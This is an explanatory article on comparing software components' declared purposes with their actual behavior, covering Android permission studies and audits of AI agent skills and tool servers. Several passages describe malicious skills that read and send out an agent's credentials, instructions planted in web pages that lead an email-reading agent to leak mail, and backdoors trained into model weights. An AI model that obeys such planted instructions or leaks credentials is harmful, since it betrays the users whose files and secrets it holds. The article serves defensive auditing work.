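# Checking whether an AI component's declared purpose matches what it actually does

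## What it means for a component to do what it says

Most software systems contain parts that their owners did not write. People install apps on their phones, programmers add packages from public registries, and companies build products around AI models that another organization trained. A component is any part obtained from someone else and added to a system. The person who adds it usually knows it through its declaration, which is everything its author states about it. A declaration can include a description, a list of requested permissions, a privacy label, a manifest (a machine-readable file of facts about the component) or a model card (the document that accompanies a published AI model). A mismatch is any difference between the declaration and what the component does.

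Security researchers have looked for mismatches between what phone apps claim to do and what they actually do since the early 2010s. The problem has returned with AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands and calling other software. Agents can load skills published by strangers, and for a while ClawHub, a public marketplace for skills, required publishers only to have a week-old account on the code-hosting site GitHub. After a campaign of malicious uploads to ClawHub was discovered in February 2026, the company Koi Security counted 341 malicious skills among 2,857, according to *ASTELD* (2026), a classification framework for agents.

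### What each kind of component declares, and to whom

An Android app comes with two declarations. In the manifest, the developer lists every permission the app might request, such as access to the camera. According to Google's Android Developers documentation, this list is read by app stores and users. The phone grants some permissions automatically at installation, but the app has to ask for the more sensitive ones. On the Google Play store, the developer also fills in a Data safety form about the data the app collects and shares, and users see the answers before they download the app. Google reviews the form but holds the developer alone responsible for its accuracy, because only the developer has all the information needed to complete it.

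The operating system enforces the permission list, so an app that omits the calendar permission cannot open the calendar. Nothing enforces the Data safety form this way, so an app can contradict it without any error appearing on the phone.

A package is code that programmers add to their own programs, usually from a registry such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Its manifest gives the version, the license and the other packages it depends on. Neither registry requires a list of the package's capabilities, which are the kinds of actions that matter for security, such as reading files, using credentials or sending data over the network. By default, a package for formatting dates can open any file that the program using it can open. Programmers who don't read the code have to rely on the description and the author's reputation.

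An agent skill is a folder of instructions, and often scripts, for one kind of task. Its main file, a text file called SKILL.md, opens with a short metadata header. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format, requires the header to include a name and a description of up to 1,024 characters. The agent loads both at startup for every installed skill and reads the full instructions only after it has picked the skill for a task. On ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, authors also list the environment variables, command-line programs and configuration files that the skill needs, as set out in OpenClaw's *Skill format*. ClawHub shows the description to people as the search summary. It also compares the list with the skill's code and flags mismatches, such as an API key that the code uses but the header omits. The header therefore serves the user, the marketplace and the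 agent.

A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Each tool has a name, a description and an input schema, which the language model uses to choose among tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a part of the specification, includes a sample tool named get_weather with the description "Get current weather information for a location". The description doesn't cover what the server does with the location afterwards. Tool authors can add four optional hints that indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a repeat call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) concede in a post on the hints that a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Client software must therefore treat the hints as untrusted unless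 it has other grounds to trust the server.

The declaration of a skill or tool server guides the agent as well as informing the user. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillProbe*, a system for auditing skills, stress that agents select a skill by its description while its scripts carry out the task, so neither the agent nor the user is likely to notice when the scripts do something else. The stakes are also higher than with most packages. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, observes that a malicious skill needs no conventional exploit because it acts with the agent's own access to files, shells and credential managers.

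The remaining kind of component is the AI model. Its model card is written for developers who might build on the model. The comparison below fits models so poorly that they are covered separately at the end.

### Declared and actual capabilities

*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) compares the set of capabilities a component declares (D) with the set it actually has (A). Capabilities in A but not in D are undeclared, and those in D but not in A are over-declared. Both sets have to use the same vocabulary, which in this paper is a fixed list of 29 capabilities. Otherwise, no program could match the phrase "fetches the forecast" with a line of code that opens a network connection.

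The header of a hypothetical weather skill declares network access and permission to use the calendar, and its description offers forecasts for the day's appointments. Its script fetches a forecast over the network but never opens the calendar. The script also reads the file that stores the agent's credentials.

| Capability | In D | In A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | yes | yes | match |
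| Calendar access | yes | no | over-declared |
| Reading credentials | no | yes | undeclared |

So D = {network, calendar} and A = {network, credentials}, which gives A minus D = {credentials} and D minus A = {calendar}. Guo and colleagues sort skills into four classes (match, over-declaration, under-declaration and mixed), and this skill is mixed.

Whether a component counts as matching its declaration depends on how finely the vocabulary divides capabilities. If "file access" were a single capability, a skill that declared it to save forecasts could read the credentials file and still count as a match. Guo and colleagues partly guard against this by recording each capability as a resource and a level of access to it, which distinguishes reading the calendar from changing it.

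Real components have shown undeclared behavior like that in the example. Gen Agent Trust Hub's February 2026 audit record, *weather-data-fetcher* (2026), describes a weather skill whose code read the agent's credentials file and sent the contents to an outside server. *ASTELD* mentions a harmless-looking weather assistant that stole API keys from a file with the same name as that credentials file.

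Finding A is harder for a skill than for an app, because a skill's instructions are part of its behavior. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) distinguishes a code channel, in which harm comes from scripts, from an instruction channel, in which it comes from text that the agent reads and obeys. A weather skill with no scripts could still have credential reading in A if its instructions included opening the credential file. Wu and colleagues therefore sort a skill's contents by function rather than by file, so an instruction to the agent counts toward A even if it appears in the header, where declarations normally go.

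### Why a declared capability may go unused

The calendar entry could be in D minus A for several reasons, and the set difference doesn't show which one applies.

Perhaps the author started from a template that contained the calendar permission and left it in. Wu and colleagues class this kind of unused authority as a breach of least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the permissions it needs. The extra permission does no harm today, but whoever controls the next version of the skill inherits access that the user has already granted.

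Or perhaps the author meant to write the appointment feature and never did. The user is then missing a function, which is more a quality problem than a security one. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, found this to be common. They audited 575 skills and confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies by hand. Documented behavior that the code did not implement accounted for 24.5 percent of the inconsistencies in skills from GitHub and 45.6 percent of those in a curated benchmark.

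Another possibility is that an earlier version did read the calendar and nobody updated the header after the feature was removed. A description can also go stale when someone adds a feature without updating the text, which puts the feature in A minus D. Much staleness doesn't affect the capability sets. One skill in the audit by Fan and colleagues named version 6 of a charting library in one place and version 7.9.0 in another, which can break a chart without changing what the skill can access. Dead links, changed outside services and outdated dependencies together made up about 9 percent of the inconsistencies in the GitHub skills.

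The remedy differs in each case: deleting the permission, either writing the feature or withdrawing the promise, or correcting the text. If a reviewer reports only "calendar: over-declared", the author has to guess which remedy applies.

Only 2 of Fan and colleagues' 1,182 findings concern functions that the code has and the documentation omits, but this count does not measure how common such functions are, because their tool suppresses these cases by default as typically benign. Wu and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They see undeclared functions as the operational risk, because a skill that silently reads credentials is more dangerous than one that fails to deliver a feature. The two groups disagree because they are studying different questions. Fan and colleagues study whether a skill helps an agent finish its task, and an extra function seldom interferes with that.

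### What the sets leave out

Network access is the only row of the table that matches, and it is also how the stolen credentials would leave the machine. The sets record that the skill sends data but not where the data goes. Tracing the data does not always reveal this either. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their tracing records the type of operation at each end but no destination, so a call to the skill's own service looks like a call to any other host. Official declarations can also omit where data goes. In its Data safety section, Google does not require developers to declare some transfers to other parties as "shared".

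A also omits the conditions under which a component acts. It is the same whether the weather skill reads credentials on every run or only on one date next spring. Some conditions lie outside the component. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol give the example of an email search tool, whose safety depends on what else the agent has loaded. If the agent can also read untrusted web pages and send messages, someone who plants instructions on a page may be able to extract the mail. Comparing D and A for the email tool alone would not reveal this risk.

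Intent is missing too, although the usual definition of a malicious skill depends on it. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* defines such a skill by code or instructions intentionally designed to cause harmful or unauthorized actions. An undeclared capability alone settles little, as a scan from the ClawHub marketplace shows (*ClawScan security*, 2026). The scanned skill helps people deploy OpenClaw. Its registry entry listed no required environment variables, yet the skill read a file of them and validated the secrets inside. Judged by the sets alone, it resembles the weather skill. The scanner noted the mismatch but rated the skill benign with medium confidence, since a deployment helper has an obvious reason to check secrets. A small language model made that judgment and could be wrong, but a human reviewer would also start by asking whether the stated purpose explains the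 access.

A component can also be harmful when its declared capabilities, D, match its actual capabilities, A. For example, a backup skill could declare file reading and network access, have exactly those capabilities, and use them to send the user's files to a thief.

### How reviewers find out what a component does

Static analysis examines a component without running it. For the weather skill, a reviewer or a program searches the script for any line that opens the credentials file. The method covers code that rarely runs, but it misses actions that the code assembles or chooses at run time. Wu and colleagues list this among the limits of their system.

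Dynamic analysis runs the component under observation, usually in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. For a weather component, the reviewer plants a fake credentials file, asks for a forecast and watches whether anything opens the file. Any behavior the reviewer observes did happen, whereas static analysis may flag behavior that never occurs when the component runs. But a clean run covers only the requests and conditions tested.

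Data-flow analysis, which many papers call taint analysis, traces data from where a program reads it (the source) to where the program sends or uses it (the sink). It can work on the code as text or on a running program. In the example, it distinguishes between two skills that have the same A. One reads an API key and sends it to a stranger, while the other reads the key, uses it on the spot and sends out only a city name.

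Even a careful reading of every file in a skill can't fully establish what the skill will do, because the agent's model decides what to do with the text. Fan and colleagues gave three models tasks that led them into a known inconsistency. The models followed it and failed in 12, 24 and 30 percent of runs respectively, although they had read the skill in nearly all of them. Strictly speaking, A belongs to a skill together with the model that runs it.

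Any of these methods will make some errors, and three measures describe them. Wu and colleagues, for example, tested their detector on 404 malicious and 502 benign skills. It flagged 386 skills, 375 of which were malicious.

- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 375 of 386, or 97 percent.
- Recall is the share of bad items that the detector flags: 375 of 404, or 93 percent.
- The false positive rate is the share of good items that it wrongly flags: 11 of 502, or 2.2 percent.

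Precision depends heavily on the share of skills that are malicious, which was almost half in this test. In a marketplace of 10,000 skills where 1 percent are malicious, a detector with the same recall and false positive rate would catch about 93 of the 100 malicious skills and wrongly flag about 217 good ones, and precision would fall to 30 percent. Recall depends on which malicious skills the testers chose. Wu and colleagues generated 360 of their 404 using published attack methods. The detector caught 28 of the 44 found in the wild, or 64 percent.

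### Why models are different

All of this assumes that someone can, at least in principle, tell what a component does by reading it. A script that opens the credentials file contains an instruction to open a file. But a model consists mostly of weights, often many billions of numbers adjusted during training. The software that runs the model multiplies and adds these numbers in much the same sequence whether the output is a translated recipe or a password from earlier in the conversation, so a reviewer can't tell from a complete list of the arithmetic operations which of the two the model will produce.

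A model on its own also does not open files or connect to servers. It produces text or other output, and the program around it turns some of that output into actions. The closest equivalent to A would be a description of which outputs follow which inputs, but there are far too many inputs to try. Testers try only a sample, so they may miss a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that someone has trained into the weights to appear only under a chosen condition.

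The declared purpose, D, is no easier to define. A model card typically gives intended uses, an outline of the training data, benchmark scores and known limitations. A statement such as "Intended for research and general assistance" rules out nothing that a test could detect. A benchmark score is testable, but it measures average performance on one set of questions and doesn't specify what the model must never do. By contrast, a single observation can refute "Does not read credentials". To check a model this way, a reviewer will usually have to write a specific prohibition first, for instance that the model never copies text from a user's private files into a web request, and then look for inputs that make the model violate it.

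## Comparing the permissions an app requests with those it uses

Android's list of permissions provides a common vocabulary for comparing an app's declared and actual capabilities. The app's manifest lists the declared set, D, and a reviewer can find the actual set, A, by working out which permissions the code needs. An app over-declares if D contains any permission that is not in A, and research on Android calls such an app "overprivileged".

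Android 2.2, the version current in 2010, defined 134 permissions. Normal permissions covered nuisances such as changing the wallpaper, and dangerous ones covered actions such as sending text messages or reading the contacts. The most powerful permissions went almost exclusively to software that came with the phone. Before installing an app, users saw the permissions it requested and could either accept them all or cancel the installation.

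Android enforces the list by sending requests, such as one to switch on Bluetooth, to a separate system process that checks for the permission before acting. The Linux kernel checks permissions for network connections. An app's code may include calls that need a permission the app hasn't requested, but those calls return an error or an empty result when they run. *Security and Privacy Assessment of U.S. and Non-U.S. Android E-Commerce Applications* (2025) counted an average of nearly eight of these missing or "ghost" permissions per app, often from third-party libraries. Because undeclared use mostly fails, researchers have concentrated on permissions that apps request but never use.

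### How Stowaway finds unused permissions

In *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), Felt, Chin and colleagues built Stowaway, a tool that finds unused permissions by static analysis. They first had to map which permission each Android method requires, because Google had published no complete list and the checks were scattered throughout the platform's code.

The team therefore modified a copy of Android 2.2 to log every permission check and ran automated tests against it. A test generator reached 60 percent of the platform's 16,732 public and private methods. A second tool, whose tests the researchers could edit by hand, raised coverage to 85 percent. They then ran the tests for guarded methods with and without the permission. A map entry was correct if the call failed without the permission and succeeded with it. The finished map listed 1,259 methods that check permissions. The official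 documentation listed 78 and was wrong about six of them. One of the wrong entries named a permission that does not exist, and five of the apps the team later studied requested it.

Stowaway then disassembles an app and extracts its calls to Android methods. It also looks for the addresses of system databases, such as the contacts database, and for messages that the app exchanges with other apps or the system. It uses these to compute the largest set of permissions the app could need, then subtracts that set from the permissions the app requests.

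Suppose a photo-sharing app requests access to the camera, the internet and the contacts. Its code opens a network connection, contains the address of the contacts database, and asks the phone's own camera app to take the picture. Stowaway cannot tell whether the app reads the contacts or changes them, so it assumes both:

- Requested: {CAMERA, INTERNET, READ_CONTACTS}
- Largest possible need: {INTERNET, READ_CONTACTS, WRITE_CONTACTS}
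- Requested minus largest need: {CAMERA}

The photo-sharing app over-declares the camera permission because only the camera app needs it. Stowaway's generous estimate of need prevents some false warnings, but it also causes the tool to miss some real cases of over-declaration. For example, Stowaway would not have flagged the app for requesting WRITE_CONTACTS without ever changing a contact.

### What Felt and colleagues found

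The researchers first checked 40 apps by hand. Stowaway had flagged 18 of them, with 42 warnings in total, 3 of which were wrong. Precision was therefore 93 percent, although the paper reports the result as a 7 percent false positive rate. All three errors came from gaps in the map. Two apps used permissions through shell commands, and one displayed a web page that requested the user's location. The team did not measure recall.

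Stowaway flagged 323 of the remaining 900 apps (35.8 percent) as having extra permissions. Among the 795 apps where it could account for every call, it flagged 32.7 percent. Of the flagged apps, 56 percent had one extra permission and only 6 percent had more than four. Felt and colleagues concluded that most developers were trying to request the right permissions but getting some wrong.

The causes they identified support this. Of the apps that requested the camera permission needlessly, 81 percent opened the phone's default camera app to take the picture, and 82 percent of apps with an unneeded internet permission opened a page in the browser. Developers also confused permissions with similar names or copied bad advice. For example, the third Google result for one system message contained the false claim that receiving it required a permission.

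Other requests were leftovers. Some released apps still had a permission for faking the phone's location during tests, and 8 percent of the over-declaring apps requested location permissions that Android had deprecated in 2008. According to the survey *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026), development tools do not make programmers remove deprecated permissions, and programmers under pressure to add features have little time to check.

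Some extra requests may have been deliberate, though. At the time, phones did not install an update automatically if it asked for more permissions than the previous version. A developer could keep updates automatic by requesting permissions before the app needed them.

### Calls that the analysis cannot resolve

Some programs use reflection, which means they choose which method to call while running. The code may assemble the method's name from pieces of text, so a tool that reads the code can't easily tell which method is called. Reflection is not suspicious in itself. In Felt and colleagues' sample, 61 percent of the apps used it, for example to handle Android classes whose names had changed between versions.

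Stowaway traced the text values where it could, and the researchers examined 21 popular libraries by hand, but 105 apps still had unresolved calls. Stowaway flagged 53.3 percent of these apps, well above the rate for the others. The researchers suspected that unresolved calls had caused false warnings and that developers of complicated apps had made more real errors. If an app contains unresolved calls, a reviewer should treat a permission that seems unused as unexplained, since one of those calls may need it.

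Code that never runs causes the opposite error. Stowaway counts it as use, so a permission needed only by an abandoned feature looks justified.

An app's native code, written in languages such as C++ rather than Java, can reach Android's system services only through Java code, which Stowaway can read. The kernel checks the native code's access to files and the network. Native code inside Android itself was a larger problem, because researchers who built later permission maps had left it out.

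### How the map changes the result

Android changes with every release, so Stowaway's map soon went out of date. In 2012, Wei, Gomez and colleagues ran Stowaway on 1,703 versions of 237 popular apps for *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem*. They found that 25.2 percent of the apps over-declared from the start and continued to, while another 19.6 percent began to over-declare as they added permissions. One of the permissions most often involved in the second group was for near-field communication (NFC), the technology behind contactless payment. Android introduced it in the release after 2.2, the version Stowaway's map describes. Unless someone had updated the map, Stowaway would have counted an app that used NFC properly as over-declaring.

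Other researchers built maps by analyzing Android's source code instead of testing it. In *DPERM*, Bogdănaş (2017) compared several maps and found large differences. PScout, an early map, contained implausible entries, such as one that listed permission to change the Wi-Fi state as a requirement for a method that lists open windows. Axplorer, a more precise successor, had only 45 entries for methods that require dangerous permissions. Bogdănaş's own map, compiled mainly from documentation, had 120, and the two maps shared 27.

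*NATIDROID* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) then found permission checks in Android's native code that the maps had missed. An app opens the camera by calling a Java method, but the permission check is in a C++ file several calls further down. Axplorer and another map, Arcade, covered only the Java part, so both treated the camera permission as unnecessary for that call. NatiDroid follows calls from Java into C++ and found between 449 and 464 missing entries, depending on the Android version.

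With the older maps, about 96 percent of apps seemed to request permissions they did not use. The new entries exposed at least one false warning in about 71 percent of 9,475 apps from Google Play, and most of these false warnings were about internet access. The affected apps could still request other permissions they did not use. The average number of seemingly unneeded permissions per app fell from 6.88 to 6.03 with Arcade's map and from 4.36 to 3.52 with Axplorer's. The false warnings that NatiDroid found therefore made up roughly 12 percent of all warnings with Arcade's map and 19 percent with Axplorer's.

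The choice between Arcade and Axplorer affects the result more than NatiDroid's correction does. Even after the correction, results from the two maps differ by about 2.5 permissions per app, and they can't both be right. The researchers inspected 100 apps by hand and found no false warnings, but for 95 of them they checked the code against the same map, so they couldn't have detected gaps in it. They gave the other five a better test by removing the disputed permissions and running the apps. All five worked as before, but that is a small sample.

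The most recent large measurement has the same weakness. In *Many a Little Makes a Mickle*, Liao and Xing (2026) examined 9,875 apps with at least 10 million downloads each and found unused permissions in 1,952. One deprecated permission, BROADCAST_STICKY, appeared in 248 apps. When they checked 30 flagged apps by hand, 77 percent of the apps and 71 percent of the individual permissions were correctly flagged. They attribute most of the errors to outdated maps. If that precision holds for the whole sample, about 15 percent of the apps request permissions they don't use, not counting any the tool missed.

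| Study | Apps | Share flagged | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt and colleagues (2011) | 900 | 35.8% | tests of Android 2.2 |
| Wei and colleagues (2012) | 237, in several versions | 44.8% | Stowaway's |
| Li and colleagues (2021) | about 10,400 | about 96% | Arcade or Axplorer, uncorrected |
| Liao and Xing (2026) | 9,875 | 19.8% | reused from earlier work |

These figures do not show a trend, because the permission map changed along with the apps. Liao and Xing's analysis failed on about 31 percent of the apps they selected, mostly because large apps exceeded the time limit. Any method that reuses a permission map also has that map's gaps. This applies to CHABADA, a tool that compares app descriptions with behavior, because it uses Stowaway's map.

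### What run-time prompts changed

Up to and including Android 5, users had to accept all the permissions an app requested or not install it. Since Android 6, apps have had to ask for dangerous permissions while running, and users can refuse.

The change made over-declaration less harmful. An app that lists the camera in its manifest but never asks for it never gets access. Bogdănaş found unused permissions in 24 of 106 open-source apps that had moved to the new system, and considered them a problem only on phones with older Android versions. Bogdănaş reported the issue to six of the developers, and three replied and fixed it. In one case, Android's build system had added the permission automatically because the app used certain libraries.

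That assessment may be too generous, because Android sorts permissions into groups. Once a user has approved one permission in a group, the phone can grant others in the same group without asking. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) confirmed that this still happens in Android 16. Among 2.2 million apps with more than one version, 17 percent had gained permissions this way. In 14 of Bogdănaş's 24 apps, the unused permission belonged to the same group as one the app used properly. A later version of such an app could start using the extra permission without a new prompt.

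Whether a prompt makes sense to the user also depends on its timing. A user who has just opened a map can see why the app requests their location. Liao and Xing found that 7.6 percent of the apps appeared to request permissions at startup, before the user had chosen any feature that would explain the request.

### Which skill permissions an agent enforces

To apply Stowaway's method to agent skills, a reviewer would need a fixed list of guarded operations and an agent that enforces it. Most agents have a list of tools, but the tools are too broad to serve as permissions. An agent's shell tool can read files, delete them and send data over the network, so its map entry would have to include nearly every capability. A skill's instructions are also written in sentences rather than method calls. Wu and colleagues and Guo and colleagues check skills for over-declaration, but they use their own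 capability lists, which no agent enforces.

The closest thing to a permission list in the Agent Skills format is an optional header field called allowed-tools. The Agent Skills specification defines it as a list of tools that are "pre-approved to run" and describes it as experimental, with support that may vary. The software developer Willison (2025) called the whole specification "quite heavily under-specified".

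Support for the field varies, even between products from one company. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, applies the field when it authorizes tools, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, does not read it. The paper describes the field as a restriction that some products apply and others ignore, and warns that it can give users false confidence.

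Even where an agent honors the field, it may pre-approve tools rather than restrict them, meaning that the agent can use the listed tools without asking the user. A third-party tutorial, Claude with Skills' *lesson 03 allowed tools*, states that in Claude Code the field does not limit which tools Claude can use. A skill that lists only a file-reading tool could therefore still use the shell, subject to any prompts or prohibitions the user has set. On Android, leaving a permission out of the manifest blocks the action, whereas leaving a tool out of this field only means that the usual rules apply.

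Claude Code enforces limits set by the user or the organization rather than by the skill. Anthropic describes settings that specify what the agent may and may not do, which companies can share among their developers. Claude Code also offers optional isolation of files and network access. These controls can stop a malicious skill, but a reviewer cannot use them to determine what the skill needs.

Docker Agent comes closer to Android's model. It can run a skill in a separate session, and the skill's `allowed_tools` field then limits that session to the main agent's tools that match the list. A reviewer can see which listed tools the skill doesn't use and know that the agent will enforce the list. But the list can only allow or block whole tools, so a skill with shell access is still hard to judge.

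Tool servers have a more definite interface than skills, because each tool has a name and typed inputs. An agent can refuse to call a tool, but once it calls one, it does not control what the server does. A server running on the user's computer may have all of the user's access. The optional hints in the Model Context Protocol do not help, since client software has to treat them as untrusted.

ChatGPT Plugins, an earlier system that OpenAI shut down in April 2024, was stricter. Plugins could perform only the operations in their manifests, and OpenAI reviewed each plugin before publication. Li, Wu and colleagues consider this the only widely used extension system for language models whose manifest limited what an extension could do. However, plugins ran on their providers' servers, so the manifest limited the requests ChatGPT could send but not what a provider did with the data.

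| Format or product | Declaration | Effect at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Skills specification | allowed-tools | pre-approval, if the agent supports it |
| Claude Code | allowed-tools | skips prompts for listed tools |
| Anthropic's Agent SDK | allowed-tools | none |
| Docker Agent, separate sessions | allowed_tools | limits the skill to matching tools |
| Model Context Protocol | behavior hints | no guarantee |

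*SkillGuard* (2026) proposes an Android-style manifest for skills. Each entry names a capability and specifies whether the agent should allow it, ask the user or refuse. An entry can be narrower than a whole tool, for example by limiting file access to one folder. A reviewer could look for unused entries in such a manifest, much as Stowaway looks for unused permissions.

A fixed list of permissions would still allow too much for some tasks. *SkillScope* (2026) argues that whether a skill has too much privilege depends on the task. A publishing skill needs network access to post an article but not to correct its spelling, and a manifest for the whole skill would allow that access in both cases. Android's run-time prompts address a similar problem by requesting a permission when the app needs it.

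Language models cannot yet reliably write the missing permission list either. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), which studies how to derive permissions from skills, cites a benchmark in which coding agents often omitted permissions they needed and included unnecessary ones.

For now, a reviewer can make a limited version of this comparison by checking allowed-tools for tools that neither the skill's instructions nor its scripts use. Where the agent treats listed tools as pre-approved, each unused entry removes a prompt that might have alerted the user. Entries can also be too broad. A skill that runs only git commands should list shell access for those commands alone, which Claude Code's syntax permits. Finding undeclared capabilities requires a different method, because a skill can use tools that aren't on the list.

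## Comparing an app's written claims with its behavior

An app can request exactly the permissions it uses and still do things its users would not expect. For example, a restaurant guide that reads the user's phone number may have a permission list that matches its code, even though nothing in its description suggests that it reads the number. To find such mismatches, a reviewer has to compare the app's behavior with what its developer tells users in the store description, privacy policy and privacy label. These texts are harder to process than a permission list because developers can describe the same function in many ways or leave it out.

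### Looking for a sentence that explains a permission

*WHYPER* (Pandita, Xiao and colleagues, 2013) presents a tool, also called WHYPER, that checks whether an app's description gives any reason for a permission the app requests. The tool marks the sentences that imply a need for the permission. If an app requests access to the calendar and the tool marks nothing, the app store could warn users or ask the developer for an explanation.

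A keyword search does this job badly. It would match "contact me if there is a bad translation", which has nothing to do with the phone's address book, and miss an offer to share something with friends by email, which implies reading the contacts without using the word. WHYPER therefore analyzes the grammar of each sentence. It first splits the description into sentences and treats names such as "Google maps" as single units. A standard parser then labels the grammatical relations between the words, and WHYPER arranges them in a tree, with things at the ends of the branches and actions where the branches meet.

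WHYPER compares this tree with a graph of the permission, which the researchers derived from Android's programming documentation. The graph for reading contacts includes contacts, their parts (such as phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays) and the actions an app can perform on each. WHYPER marks a sentence if its tree contains one of these things, or a synonym, together with a matching action.

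One description in the study contained the sentence "Also you can share the yoga exercise to your friends via Email and SMS". WHYPER finds no mention of contacts, so it searches for the parts of a contact and finds "Email". It then moves up the tree to "share", which a dictionary of word meanings rates as similar to "send", one of the actions listed for email. WHYPER therefore marks the sentence as a reason for reading the contacts. The phrase "contact me" doesn't match because "contact" is used there as an action rather than a thing.

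The researchers tested WHYPER on 581 popular apps that requested permission to read contacts, read the calendar or record audio. They labeled all 9,953 sentences in the apps' descriptions by hand and identified 763 that explained one of these permissions. WHYPER marked 751 sentences as explanations, 622 of them correctly, for a precision of 82.8 percent and a recall of 81.5 percent. Keyword search had about the same recall, but its precision was 41.6 percentage points lower. For the contacts permission, keyword search wrongly marked 265 sentences, compared with 18 for WHYPER.

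Some of WHYPER's errors came from its limited knowledge of the world. It wrongly marked "You can now turn recordings into ringtones" as a reason to record audio, because its dictionary rated "turn" as similar to "start". It missed "Blow into the mic to extinguish the flame like a real candle", because Android's documentation does not connect blowing with recording. The language models that researchers now use to extract claims from agent skills should handle such sentences better.

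Wrongly marking a sentence is more dangerous for a reviewer than missing one, because it makes an unexplained permission look explained, while a missed sentence only causes a false alarm. Of the 581 descriptions, 109 contained at least one sentence that WHYPER wrongly marked, and 86 contained at least one that it missed.

These figures measure how well WHYPER interprets sentences, not how well it finds misbehaving apps. The tool compares two declarations, the description and the permission list, and never examines the app's code. Pandita and colleagues state that it does not try to detect lies, and they assume that users would notice an odd claim in a description. But a voice-notes app can give an honest reason for using the microphone and also eavesdrop. The researchers also did not expect the method to work for internet access, which nearly every app uses.

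Descriptions also leave out a lot of harmless behavior because they are advertisements with a character limit. In *Revisiting the Description-to-Behavior Fidelity in Android applications* (2016), Yu, Luo and colleagues therefore added the privacy policy and the app's code to the comparison. For example, a yoga app's description doesn't explain why it requests the user's location, but its privacy policy mentions collecting location data. Another app requests permission to access the user's location but never uses it. The two additions removed between 8.1 and 65.5 percent of the false alarms from tools that used only descriptions and permissions.

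Whether the alarm about the yoga app was false depends on what the reviewer is looking for. Yu and colleagues wanted to detect malware, and a practice the developer discloses is poor evidence of it. A user who wants to know whether the app collects their location might still welcome the warning, since few people read privacy policies.

### Comparing an app with others like it

Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues (2014), in *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions*, avoided interpreting each sentence of a description by assuming that apps with similar descriptions should behave similarly. Their tool, CHABADA, groups apps by description and then searches each group for apps that use the phone's sensitive functions in unusual ways.

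The researchers repeatedly downloaded the 150 most popular free apps in each of Google Play's 30 categories during the winter and spring of 2013. They dropped apps with too little English text in the description and apps that made no sensitive calls, which left 22,521. One was London Restaurants & Pubs, a guide described as offering maps, directions and places to eat.

CHABADA first reduces the words of each description to their stems, so that "playing" and "player" both become "plai". It then applies topic modeling, a statistical method for finding groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts. The researchers set the number of topics to 30 and chose names for them after seeing the results. One topic includes "map", "track" and "gps", and another includes "recip", "cake" and "chicken". Each app gets a probability for each topic. The app London Restaurants got 59.8 percent for "navigation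 and travel", 19.9 percent for "food and recipes" and 14.0 percent for "travel".

The k-means algorithm then clusters the apps, using these probabilities as coordinates. It places a chosen number of centers among the apps and assigns each app to the nearest center. In the paper's four-topic example, one app has the coordinates (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0). It lies 0.24 from an app at (0.5, 0.3, 0, 0.2) and 1.05 from one at (0, 0, 0.7, 0.3), so it shares a cluster with the nearer app. The researchers tried different numbers of clusters and chose 32, the number at which apps best fit their own cluster and least resembled those in other clusters. London Restaurants joined 1,272 other apps in a cluster for navigation and travel.

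Next, CHABADA lists the sensitive calls in each app's code, which are the calls that need a permission according to Stowaway's map. It ignores a call if the app does not request that permission. Every remaining call becomes a yes-or-no feature. CHABADA uses calls instead of permissions because one permission can cover several calls, so the calls give a more detailed picture of each app.

CHABADA's last step is to detect outliers with a one-class support vector machine. Unlike most classifiers, which learn from labeled examples of good and bad apps, it needs only examples of normal ones. Within each cluster, it learns a boundary around the usual combinations of calls. The farther an app falls outside the boundary, the higher CHABADA ranks it as an outlier.

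London Restaurants uses the internet and the phone's location, as most travel apps do, but it also calls functions that return the device identifier, the phone number and the user's accounts, which is rare in its cluster. The app sent this information to an advertising service that its description did not mention. Gorla and colleagues considered the app possible malware and its behavior certainly unexpected. They note that if the developer had disclosed the advertising, the app would have been in an "advertisements" cluster and would not have been an outlier.

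### What the outliers turned out to be

The researchers took the five highest-ranked outliers from each cluster, 160 apps in all, and one of them inspected each app's description and code.

| Verdict | Apps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious: undisclosed behavior against the user's interests | 42 | 26% |
| Dubious: undisclosed behavior that may be harmless | 20 | 13% |
| Benign | 98 | 61% |

Many of the malicious apps were simple products, such as mosquito repellents and wallpapers, with advertising libraries that collected phone numbers, locations and email addresses. The libraries' makers paid the app developers for the data. The dubious apps included Yahoo! Mail, which could send text messages for no stated reason.

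CHABADA put some benign apps in the wrong cluster, such as Hamster Life, a pet-training game that it grouped with religious wallpapers. Other benign apps did something unusual but described it openly. SoundCloud, for example, records audio so that users can share their music.

A list on which 39 percent of the entries deserve attention is useful to a reviewer. Reviewing the whole list uncovered 62 apps with undisclosed behavior and took at most about eight and a half hours, with about two minutes for each benign app and up to five for each of the others. However, the result depends on one person's judgment and does not show how many mismatches remained further down the rankings.

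In a second experiment, the researchers tested CHABADA on 172 known malicious apps. They repeated the test with Google Play's categories instead of the clusters, and again with all apps in a single group.

| Grouping | Malware caught | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters based on descriptions | 56% | 16% |
| Google Play categories | 47% | 16% |
| No grouping | 24% | 15% |

Clustering more than doubled the share of malware caught, with almost no increase in false alarms. CHABADA did this without training on any malware, which could make it useful against new attacks. But if 1 percent of 10,000 apps were malicious, it would catch 56 of the 100 malicious apps and flag almost 1,600 benign ones, so only about 3 percent of the apps it flagged would be malicious. A store could use the ranking to decide which apps to inspect first, but could not reject every app CHABADA flags.

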